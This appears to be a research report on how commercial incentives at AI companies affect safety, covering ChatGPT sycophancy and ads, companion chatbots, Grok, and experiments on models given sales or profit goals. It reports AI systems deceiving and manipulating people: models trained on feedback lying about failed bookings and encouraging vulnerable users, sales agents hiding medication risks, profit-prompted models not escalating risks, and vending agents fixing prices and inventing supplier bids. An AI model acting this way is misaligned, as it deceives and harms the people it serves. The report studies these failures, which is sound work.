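On the four questions, OpenAI had a warning, could have held HH back for more testing, and went ahead at least partly for commercial reasons. The evidence is weakest on what OpenAI knew, because testers had said that the model felt wrong, not that it would hurt anyone, and OpenAI had not built the test that could have made their concern precise.

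The decision to go back to GG is harder to defend. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them, so OpenAI knew of the fault. It could have gone back to a still earlier version, which would presumably have flattered less, but it chose to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding. Users benefited from those gains too, so the motive was mixed, but this decision comes closer to displacement than the release of HH does.

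### Users in distress

OpenAI's staff had seen people become dependent on chatbots before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 one of its customers was Replika, an app that lets people create an AI companion. Many users fell in love with their companions, and some were distraught when Replika began charging for erotic messages. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the company's model and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed answers about eating disorders and suicide. Colleagues disagreed about whether to let adults decide for themselves. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. OpenAI chose caution in that case, though far less money was at stake than later with ChatGPT. Krueger told the Times that some of the later harm had been foreseen.

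In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received a stream of odd emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died, including Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents sued OpenAI. Reporters who look for such cases can't establish how common they are or how often the chatbot caused them.

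In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) carried out OpenAI's first study of users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The researchers analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long trial with 981 people, who agreed to use ChatGPT every day. The humanlike voice mode made no difference to how attached people became, although the researchers had expected it to increase attachment. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes.

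The trial randomly assigned people to text or voice, but participants chose how long to talk. Heavy use might therefore have made people lonelier, or lonely people might have talked more. Either way, if the heaviest users are doing worst, a company that measures rising usage has poor evidence that its product is doing people good.

After releasing a new model in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It estimated that 0.15%, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that the same percentage had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* puts the total at about three million people a week. This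 seems to be the sum of these figures, which would count anyone in two groups twice.

Any product with 800 million users will have many who are ill, so these numbers do not measure harm that ChatGPT caused. OpenAI can still use them to estimate how many people a change in the model's manner could affect. Altman said the serious problems affected a very small percentage of users in fragile states. Mental health professionals told the Times that this might understate the risk, because 5% to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking.

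### GPT-5 and the Code Orange

The new model, GPT-5, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. A team from Stanford University and the campaign group Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. OpenAI also began suggesting breaks during long sessions, searching for discussions of self-harm, and alerting parents if a child indicated plans to hurt themselves.

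Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In mid-October 2025, Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". He said it would let people choose a friendlier personality and would soon allow adults to have erotic conversations.

The same month, Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all staff. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokeswoman, said the company aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks whether people return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

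The memo is clear evidence of a commercial motive because in it the head of the product linked a safer model to disappointing use. It is weaker evidence that this motive displaced safety, since nobody has shown that OpenAI then removed GPT-5's protections for people in distress. A person can also prefer a warm tone without wanting a chatbot to endorse their delusions. OpenAI would not have to choose between growth and safety if it could make the model friendlier without making it more sycophantic.

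In December Altman declared a "code red" as Google's models improved. The Wall Street Journal reported that his memo called for better use of "user signals", including one-click feedback of the kind that had contributed to the GPT-4o problem. This suggests that OpenAI was still under pressure to train on users' approval after the post-mortem, though it now had tests that might catch the resulting problems.

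OpenAI later partly reversed course. In February 2026 it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite protests from people attached to the model. By then, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The Financial Times reported in March that the company had shelved erotic chat indefinitely.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

In 2024 Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". In January 2026 OpenAI explained its plans to show ads, and on 9 February it began showing them in the United States to adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, connects Altman's change of mind to internal documents that projected a $14bn loss by the end of 2026.

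In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads will not influence answers, that advertisers will not see conversations, and that people can turn off personalisation. OpenAI also says it puts trust ahead of revenue and does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. People who dislike ads can avoid them by paying for a higher plan, or by accepting fewer messages and no image generation on the free plan.

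OpenAI runs ad selection separately from the system that writes ChatGPT's replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning. It uses them to find ads with similar meanings, and a language model also suggests ads based on the chat. This design makes it harder for an advertiser to alter an answer, but it would not stop OpenAI from comparing two versions of ChatGPT and releasing the one whose users click on more ads. There is no evidence that OpenAI does this, but the Stern Center points out that users have no way to check.

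A company can keep the promise about time spent and still have an advertising reason to bring people back. If 5% more people use ChatGPT each day and each sees as many ads as before, OpenAI shows 5% more ads, even though nobody stays longer.

### Hitzig's comparison with Facebook

Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher who had worked on pricing and early safety policies, resigned on the day the ads began. In a New York Times essay that DT Next republished, she wrote that she did not think ads were immoral and expected the first ones to follow OpenAI's rules. But she worried that the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". Facebook had promised users control of their data and votes on policy changes, and those commitments eroded as advertising grew. She thought chatbots were riskier, because people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses,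 relationships and beliefs, believing it had no ulterior purpose.

Hitzig rejected the choice between ads and a product only the rich can afford, and proposed three alternatives. The first was to charge businesses extra when they use AI for high-value work, and use the money to fund free access for everyone else. The second was to keep ads but give binding power over data to a board that includes users' representatives. The third was to put people's data in a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to them, as the Swiss health-data cooperative MIDATA does. The business surcharge would be hard for one company to adopt alone, since its customers could move to a cheaper rival.

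Altman defended ads as a way to make better AI available to people who cannot afford a subscription. He was responding to Anthropic's Super Bowl adverts, which carried the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude", as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reported. Anthropic earns relatively little from casual users, so the promise costs it less than it would cost OpenAI. *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, by the research consultancy Forrester, predicts that Anthropic's promise will probably be temporary too.

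OpenAI's advertising rules changed quickly. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the original rules, and the company's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, gives those in force by October.

| | At launch | By October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of competing ads | Most relevant first | Relevance and advertisers' bids, among other factors |
| Advertisers allowed | Mainly household goods, local services, travel and education | Some health and finance companies as well |
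| Targeting | Current chat, past chats and earlier responses to ads | Also advertisers' lists of emails, phone numbers or phone identifiers |
| Position | Below answers | Also, in a test, while ChatGPT makes an image |
| Ads near health, mental health or politics | No | No |
| Influence on answers, according to OpenAI | None | None |

*OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed its advertising rules four times between March and August. The changes support Hitzig's argument that revenue creates pressure to loosen rules, but OpenAI had said from the start that it would add formats and categories, and its promises on answers and private conversations remained in place.

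OpenAI's ad targeting has come to look much more like Facebook's. For *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, Cox (2026) tested the system by buying ads that warned users that OpenAI hires people to read their chats. An advertiser can describe the conversations it wants to reach, or upload a list of email addresses and let OpenAI find the matching users. OpenAI replied that it deletes the files after processing them, usually within 24 hours, and that advertisers can target a list only if at least 25,000 users match. That minimum stops an advertiser from singling out one person, but it gives users no information about why they are seeing an ad. When OpenAI introduced these lists in May, PPC Land quoted an observer who recalled that Facebook had introduced similar lists and then added tools for finding people similar to those on a list.

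In August OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported ad revenue at a rate of $1bn a year. That is about $1 for each weekly user, and 0.6% of Meta's ad revenue in 2024. OpenAI had expected $2.5bn from ads in 2026, according to The Daily Upside, so it has a reason to push ads harder. Most campaigns now pay for clicks or aim for results such as sales, so data about which users will buy is worth more. By late October ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

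There is little evidence so far on how ads affect users. OpenAI says ads have had no effect on its measures of trust. Search Engine Land's *Study* reports that ads appeared on 26% of more than 50,000 commercial prompts, sometimes beside unrelated topics. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that researchers created 91 simulated accounts and found that those representing people on lower incomes were more likely to see ads. If that holds for real users, poorer people are giving more of their attention to ads in return for free access.

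Advertising has given OpenAI a new incentive to collect data and bring users back, but no document or test has yet shown that the company dropped a safety measure to protect its ad revenue.

### Character.AI and Meta's companions

A companion chatbot plays a character who acts as a friend or partner, so engagement is almost the product itself. Character.AI, the best-known company of this kind, was founded by two engineers who left Google after it declined to release their chatbot. One of them, Noam Shazeer, said large companies saw too much "brand risk" in launching anything fun. Concern for its reputation made Google careful, but the product reached the public anyway through a start-up with less to lose.

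Character.AI let teenagers use its companions from the beginning. After a mother sued in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, the company added a separate model for under-18s and more information for parents. In October 2025 it announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats, citing concerns from regulators and parents. It said under-18s made up less than 10% of its users. The company had known of serious allegations for a year before it took this measure, its strongest. No public document shows that it waited for commercial reasons, and the measure lost it some of its audience.

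In experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. But De Freitas's team also found that when users said goodbye to popular companion apps, about 40% of the replies used emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint of something the user would miss. In experiments, these tactics made people send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and some tactics made them more likely to say they would quit the app. A company that judged the tactics by that day's messages would keep them, even if they drove users away over the year.

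Meta's case is much better documented. In August 2025 Reuters reported on more than 200 pages of internal rules for the company's chatbots, which its legal, policy and engineering staff had approved. The rules allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed that the document was real. After Reuters asked about the passages allowing these conversations, Meta removed them and said they were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies.

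Meta therefore knew what its rules allowed and could change them easily. Reuters cited two people who said that Zuckerberg had scolded managers for moving too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. In further documents from New Mexico's case against Meta, which Reuters described in January 2026, safety staff warned against romantic companions for minors, and an employee wrote that managers had rejected a switch for parents to turn the chatbots off and had attributed the decision to Zuckerberg. A Meta spokesman called the documents cherry-picked and noted that they also showed Zuckerberg wanting to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. If the documents are representative, this looks like displacement, because Meta rejected a specific protection its staff had asked for, apparently to keep the product engaging. Meta announced parental controls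 in October 2025 and suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in early 2026.

### Grok's image scandal

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made permissiveness a selling point. In July 2025 it gave its chatbot, Grok, a flirtatious animated companion, and the next month it added a "spicy" mode to its image and video generator. In late December it made it easy to edit any picture on X, Musk's social network. Users began asking Grok to undress photographs of real women, and sometimes of children. From a sample of 20,000 images, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

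Most of the victims were neither customers nor advertisers, so the harm was an unusually clear externality. On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation through Grok's account on the platform to paying subscribers. This meant fewer users could abuse the feature, but it also gave people a reason to subscribe. Within a week, as several governments opened investigations and two countries blocked Grok, X said it would stop all users from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

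The Washington Post reported in February that Musk had pushed staff to make Grok more popular and had promoted a measure called "user active seconds". Safety staff at X had warned that the image tools could produce illegal material, and xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. He accused critics of wanting an excuse for censorship.

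Musk had long argued for fewer restrictions on speech, so he might have loosened Grok's limits even without a commercial reason. But his views on speech do not easily explain why xAI tracked seconds of use, or why it first responded by limiting the feature to paying users. By the Post's account, xAI had been warned and had a remedy available, which it later applied within days, and commercial reasons played a substantial part in the delay.

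### Chat data, memory and the cost of leaving

Chatbots have weaker network effects than social networks, because a person can move from ChatGPT to Claude without persuading friends to switch too. People stay mainly because of what the chatbot has stored about them. ChatGPT can save facts about a user and refer to earlier chats, so a person with diabetes, for example, doesn't have to explain their diet each time they ask for a recipe. A rival starts without that history, which makes leaving harder. OpenAI can also use memories and past chats to choose ads, so the same data makes each user more valuable to the company.

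*Is ChatGPT Safe?* (Carter, 2026) found that in December 2026 OpenAI still trained its models on consumers' chats by default, although users could switch this off. Some users complained in September that the setting had switched back on after an update or a change of plan, according to *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (The AI Downside, 2026). OpenAI said it respects people's choices. Business customers get the opposite default, perhaps because they have more bargaining power and would not tolerate the risk to their secrets. Advertising does not fully explain why AI companies want this data, since Anthropic also asked its consumers in 2025 to allow training on their chats, with the switch preset to on.

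Meta uses conversations with its AI to target ads on its social networks, except in the UK, the EU and South Korea, according to *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026). Meta says it excludes topics such as health and political views. The regional exceptions suggest that the law affects how Meta uses these conversations. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that OpenAI's European privacy policy requires consent before the company uses past chats for ads.

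Competitors have tried to make switching easier. In March 2026 Anthropic and Google introduced tools for importing a user's memories from another chatbot. In Anthropic's version, the user pastes a prompt into the old chatbot asking it to list what it has stored, then copies the answer into Claude. This method moves facts easily but leaves behind much of what made the old chatbot familiar, as the protests over GPT-4o showed.

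ChatGPT grew from 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to 1.2 billion a year later, despite a surge in uninstalls. On 28 February 2026, after OpenAI agreed to supply the US military, American uninstalls of the app rose by 295% in a day, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower, and Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the country. Forrester expected only 6% of users to move to a paid plan because of ads, and thought the heaviest users would stay because they had built their work around the product. The heaviest users also did worst in the OpenAI and MIT study, so the users with most reason to want a safer chatbot may be among the least likely to switch to one.

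## Tests of AI models given commercial goals, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's GPT-4o update suggested that training on users' approval can make a chatbot flatter them, but the company had changed several things at once and outsiders could not repeat the training. Experiments can change one thing at a time to test whether pursuing sales, clicks or profit makes a model behave less safely, even if nobody wants it to.

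A developer can train a commercial goal into a model by rewarding answers that sell or please, which changes the model itself. A business can instead put the goal in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Training requires access to the model and some expertise, but anyone who sets up a sales chatbot can write a prompt.

### Training on a thumbs-up

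In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to win approval from simulated users. Other AI models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

In one setting, the model had to book travel with a tool that failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another, people told a therapy chatbot about urges, such as wanting to take drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage those urges.

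The most worrying result from Williams and colleagues was that their model learned to identify vulnerable users even when they made up only 2% of the total, and it behaved well with the rest. Suppose that two therapy users in 100 are vulnerable, in that they give a thumbs-up to encouragement and a thumbs-down to good advice, while the other 98 do the opposite. Giving everyone good advice gets 98 thumbs-up, and giving everyone encouragement gets two. A model that can tell the two groups apart gets all 100, but a developer watching average approval would see only a small improvement.

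The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Even a standard test for sycophancy might therefore miss flattery aimed at a few people. When the researchers used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

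The researchers designed the simulation so that some users would reward harmful answers, and they describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training does if some users reward such answers, but it does not measure how many real users would do so.

### Competing for shoppers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested competition for an audience rather than thumbs-up feedback. Two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

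For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini, a model from OpenAI, then played 20 people with different personalities, who each gave their thoughts and chose a version. El and Zou trained the models on these choices by two methods:

- Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred, and discards the other.
- Text feedback does the same, but also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two versions. This can teach it which part of a pitch worked.

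El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. GPT-4o checked each message against its source for harmful content. The table gives the results for models trained with text feedback, which won slightly more often on average. A model no better than its untrained version would win 50% of contests.

| Task and harm | Model | Contests won | Harm before training | Harm after training |
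|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

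El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the election task and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the social media task. Harm rose in 18 of 20 combinations of model, method and type of harm. The exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and more accurate.

The best-known figure from the experiment, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from about 17 false posts in 1,024 to 49. The deterioration is real, but the percentage is so large partly because the starting rate was low. In the abstract, a 6.3% increase in sales is paired with 14% more deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 6.3 is the number of percentage points by which Llama beat a 50% win rate after rejection fine-tuning, while the 14% comes from text feedback. The 14% is also uncertain, because GPT-4o checked the pitches three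 times and twice found exactly the same rate of misrepresentation before and after training.

El and Zou tested whether real people agreed with the simulated shoppers. People chose the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. But they saw only the descriptions. One trained model had written that a watch case was silicone, a claim that was not in the product information. A buyer who found that the case was another material might return it and leave a bad review, so a real market could reward invented claims less than the simulation did.

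The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou described its members by age, income and other demographics instead of by biography, training still increased misrepresentation by 18% and populism by 19% on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. All the comparisons are with models without this training, so some of the change could come from further training of any kind. Training other models on randomly chosen messages would help show how much.

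On the whole, the experiment gives fair evidence that training for popularity can make a model less honest, and weak evidence about how much.

### The price of a penalty for lying

A newer experiment found a much larger effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to argue for the prosecution in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easier to identify. Another AI model played a juror, and the Qwen models' reward was the increase in its stated probability of convicting.

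Before training, the smallest model could raise a sceptical juror's probability from 10% to about 59%. After training, it raised the probability to 96%, and its invented claims increased from about one per case to more than six. After training, the models also invented more claims when persuading someone to view a house, a task that was not part of their training.

Wei and colleagues then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of dishonest or coercive tactic a model used. If inventing evidence raised the juror's belief by 0.2, the model would now lose 0.1 overall. With this penalty, the smallest model used 57% fewer bad tactics than before training, but its persuasiveness grew by only 27%, compared with about 75% in the original run. When training started from a stronger model's examples of honest persuasion, bad tactics fell by 72% and persuasiveness grew by 31%. The penalty worked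 better on coercion than on falsehood, perhaps partly because it applied only once per tactic, so inventing evidence a second time in the same case brought no further penalty.

Training the models to recognise invented claims made them almost perfect at spotting these, but they used bad tactics about as often as before.

A company that trained a sales agent this way would have to choose between honesty and sales, much as Facebook's managers did over reshares. But Wei and colleagues also found that honest tactics, such as logical argument, were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. Some of the apparent conflict between honesty and persuasion may come from training that stops at the first tactic that works.

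Not every such experiment finds harm. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that 50 steps of training on a business reward changed the rate of deception by two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Wei and colleagues trained for at least 100 steps, so the shorter run may have stopped too early to show an effect.

### Instructions to close the sale

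Prompts are easier to study, because researchers can test the most capable commercial models without retraining them. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) gave eight models the job of selling products such as food supplements, investments and holidays. Each system prompt listed the products with their profit margins, and the more profitable products were more likely to hurt the customer.

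The test used 32 situations and five levels of commercial pressure. The mildest prompt had no sales goal. The most extreme made revenue the only measure of success and included the instruction "Do not include caveats that create purchase hesitation." Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model, scored each conversation from 1 (the seller protected the customer) to 10 (the seller fully carried out harmful instructions). Petrova and Burden called a score of 7 or more a catastrophic failure.

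Six of the eight models failed this badly in 17% to 41% of scenarios under the extreme prompt. The worst was xAI's Grok 4.1, which told a customer taking blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions and discouraged them from asking a doctor. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 failed in 2%, and Claude Opus 4.5 in none.

The "missing red line" of the title refers to the finding that no model became more careful as the possible harm became more serious, and five became significantly less careful. But most models also did worst on healthcare, where mistakes can be deadly, so this pattern may partly reflect weakness on medical questions rather than a failure to account for the severity of harm.

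Claude Opus 4.5 was both one of the models tested and the judge, so its scores could have been biased. Petrova and Burden also had GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro score 450 related conversations, and both favoured Claude models by about as much as Claude did. Human scores for 100 conversations also agreed closely with Claude's. Bias in the judging therefore seems unlikely to explain the result. Another Claude model played the customer, and these checks could not show whether that made the conversations easier.

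The exact rates are less certain. The paper gives the number of catastrophic conversations as over 350 in one place and 500 in another. Prompts at the same level of pressure also vary in strength. One labelled "moderate" told the model that its sole objective was revenue and that nobody measured customer satisfaction. In one of the worst failures, Mistral Large had no commercial instruction and a prompt that put customer safety first, yet it helped a 19-year-old plan a secret trip to Syria, with a fake website to deceive the parents.

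### An ordinary profit goal

Few companies would put the extreme prompt in writing, but many might tell an AI assistant to help make money. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested this milder instruction on eight models from different developers. Each model reviewed documents for a fictional maker of cleaning products. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety coordinator pointed out that four was still below the threshold of five for reporting to the board.

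Some system prompts had an extra paragraph that began, "Your primary objective is to maximize Meridian's profitability." The paragraph warned equally against escalating routine matters and against missing important risks. Everything else stayed the same, including a company policy of telling the board about trends that could signal a serious accident.

Three AI judges classified each response by majority vote. A "permissive" response accepted the expert's reassurance and did not flag the problem. The 3,600 trials included a version of the paragraph that spelled out the consequences of both mistakes. Across all trials, the basic profit goal made permissive responses 6.8 percentage points more common and cut recommendations to tell the board by 13.9 points, from 74.4% to 60.5%.

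The risks were ambiguous by design, so some of those 139 might not have needed the board's attention. When the danger was obvious, every model recommended escalation with or without the profit goal. The average also covers large differences between models. With the profit goal, the rate of permissive answers rose by more than 15 percentage points for OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, but barely changed for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model.

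So argues that the direction of the goal matters, because a goal of safety alone had almost no effect. A follow-up with four models makes this less clear. Without the warning about escalation, a profit goal increased permissive responses by 8.3 points, "reasonable diligence" by 6.1 and a goal of profit plus safety by 6.4. The last two results narrowly missed statistical significance, but they were not clearly different from the effect of profit. Models may respond more permissively to a risk whenever a prompt includes a consideration besides safety, such as profit.

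Letting a model reason for longer may be a simple partial remedy. In a small preliminary test, it cut the effect of the profit goal on o4-mini from about 20 points to three. Longer reasoning is more expensive for the company running the model.

### Models that run a business

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model more freedom. The model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on the money in the bank at the end. The harm falls mostly on suppliers and competitors rather than on a person asking for advice.

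Several of Claude Opus 4.5's successors behaved much worse in this test. Opus 4.6 avoided paying refunds and coordinated prices with competitors, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less and showed none of the earlier deception, but also earned less. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called the next model a step back. Claude Opus 5 then made $11,182, a record at the time, while inventing bids from rival suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

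Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) found that models from three developers all deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Opus 5.5 made up price histories. GPT-6 Sol earned $14,428 on average. Opus 5.5 earned $9,235, less than its predecessor, so deception did not guarantee high profits.

Other simulations also give mixed evidence on whether deception benefits AI agents. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception among agents that bargained with incomplete information, as in Akerlof's car market. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competing in bids usually deceived without being told to. They deceived more when explicitly permitted to, but this did not help them win. One group of strong models won 80% of multi-round contests when the prompt did not mention deception and 66% when it allowed deception.

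Losses may influence AI agents' behaviour as much as greed does. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents small businesses to run, many of which went bankrupt. They found that financial pressure could change which tools the agents used, and that the tools for relieving it were often harmful. Rose found a loosely similar pattern among airlines, where weaker finances were associated with more accidents. The comparison is limited because AI agents in a simulation have no real creditors.

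### What the model with no failures shows

Claude Opus 4.5's result shows that a capable commercial model can refuse instructions to endanger a customer. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which would write such instructions, yet it could still sell a model that sometimes disobeyed them. Petrova and Burden suggest that training on conflicts between businesses and their users probably explains the result, but they did not test this.

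A model can complete a test without failing and still pose a risk. One that failed 1% of the time would get through 160 independent conversations without a failure about one time in five. With a million customers, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures. The vending results are another reason for caution, because good behaviour towards customers in one test did not carry over to later models dealing with suppliers in another. Developers can apparently reduce the problem, but they have to check again for each new model and each kind of work.

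### From a model's behaviour to a company's decision

*DarkBench* (2025) tests finished products for dark patterns, which are designs that steer people towards what benefits a company. It put 660 prompts covering six patterns to 14 models, and AI judges looked for the patterns in the replies. The prompts were meant to provoke manipulation, so the test is a poor guide to how often users encounter it in ordinary conversations.

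Research by De Freitas and colleagues on companion apps is closer to ordinary use. It found that the apps often answered a goodbye with guilt or a teasing hint. These manipulative replies could come from training on engagement, from an instruction in the prompt, or from a model imitating clingy people in its training text. Only the first two would reflect a commercial choice by the company, and nobody can tell the cause from the reply alone.

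The same problem limits what the experiments can show about displacement. Researchers chose the rewards and wrote the prompts, so the results do not show that any company has trained a model on sales or told one to hide medical risks. Responsibility may also be divided, as in Tsoy's model of a provider and the firms that use its AI. If a supplement shop writes the extreme prompt, the shop has put revenue first, while the developer may only have failed to prepare its model for such a customer. Developers block some uses. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

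These studies could still matter in a later dispute because they help answer two of the four questions that test for displacement. A developer that has read them knows of the risk, and Claude Opus 4.5 is evidence that a remedy exists. The other two questions are whether the company then dropped or delayed that remedy and whether it did so for money. Answering them requires the company's own records of what it tested and why it released the model.

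## Safety testing and release decisions at frontier AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Outsiders rarely see how a frontier AI developer decides that a model is ready for release. They rely on the companies' published rules and safety reports, on what staff have told reporters and, in Anthropic's case, on an unusually frank account by the person who led the rewrite of its rules.

When a model is mostly trained, staff and outside experts test whether it could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. They also try to trick it into ignoring its limits, which is called red-teaming. If the results are worrying, the developer adds safeguards such as classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Executives then decide whether to release the model, and the company usually publishes a report on the tests, called a system card or model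 card.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI. Anthropic's early versions consisted of if-then rules. For instance, if a model could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to strengthen its protections against misuse and theft or withhold the model.

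Delaying a model's release is expensive. Suppose a new model would earn $100m a week, and six more weeks of testing would have a 2% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise do $50bn of harm. The extra tests are worth $1bn to society. If the company would bear only $1bn of the harm, the tests are worth $20m to it, but waiting would cost it $600m in sales. Some customers might also sign up with a rival. A listed company also has to consider its share price. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, makes this point in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), and adds that investors would have reason to press a company whose safety decisions hurt its profits.

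### Less time for tests

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date that May. One person said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days with its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous abilities emerged only after two months. OpenAI said automation had made testing more efficient and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

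Automated testing saves time, but it helps less with dangers nobody has thought to write a test for. The reports are fairly good evidence that launch dates limited testing, but they don't identify a harm that another month of testing GPT-4o would have prevented.

Developers have published some safety reports late and others not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, saying that the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card and said the model was not at the frontier. A company that publishes its results late may still have tested on time, but outsiders cannot check those results until after people have started using the model.

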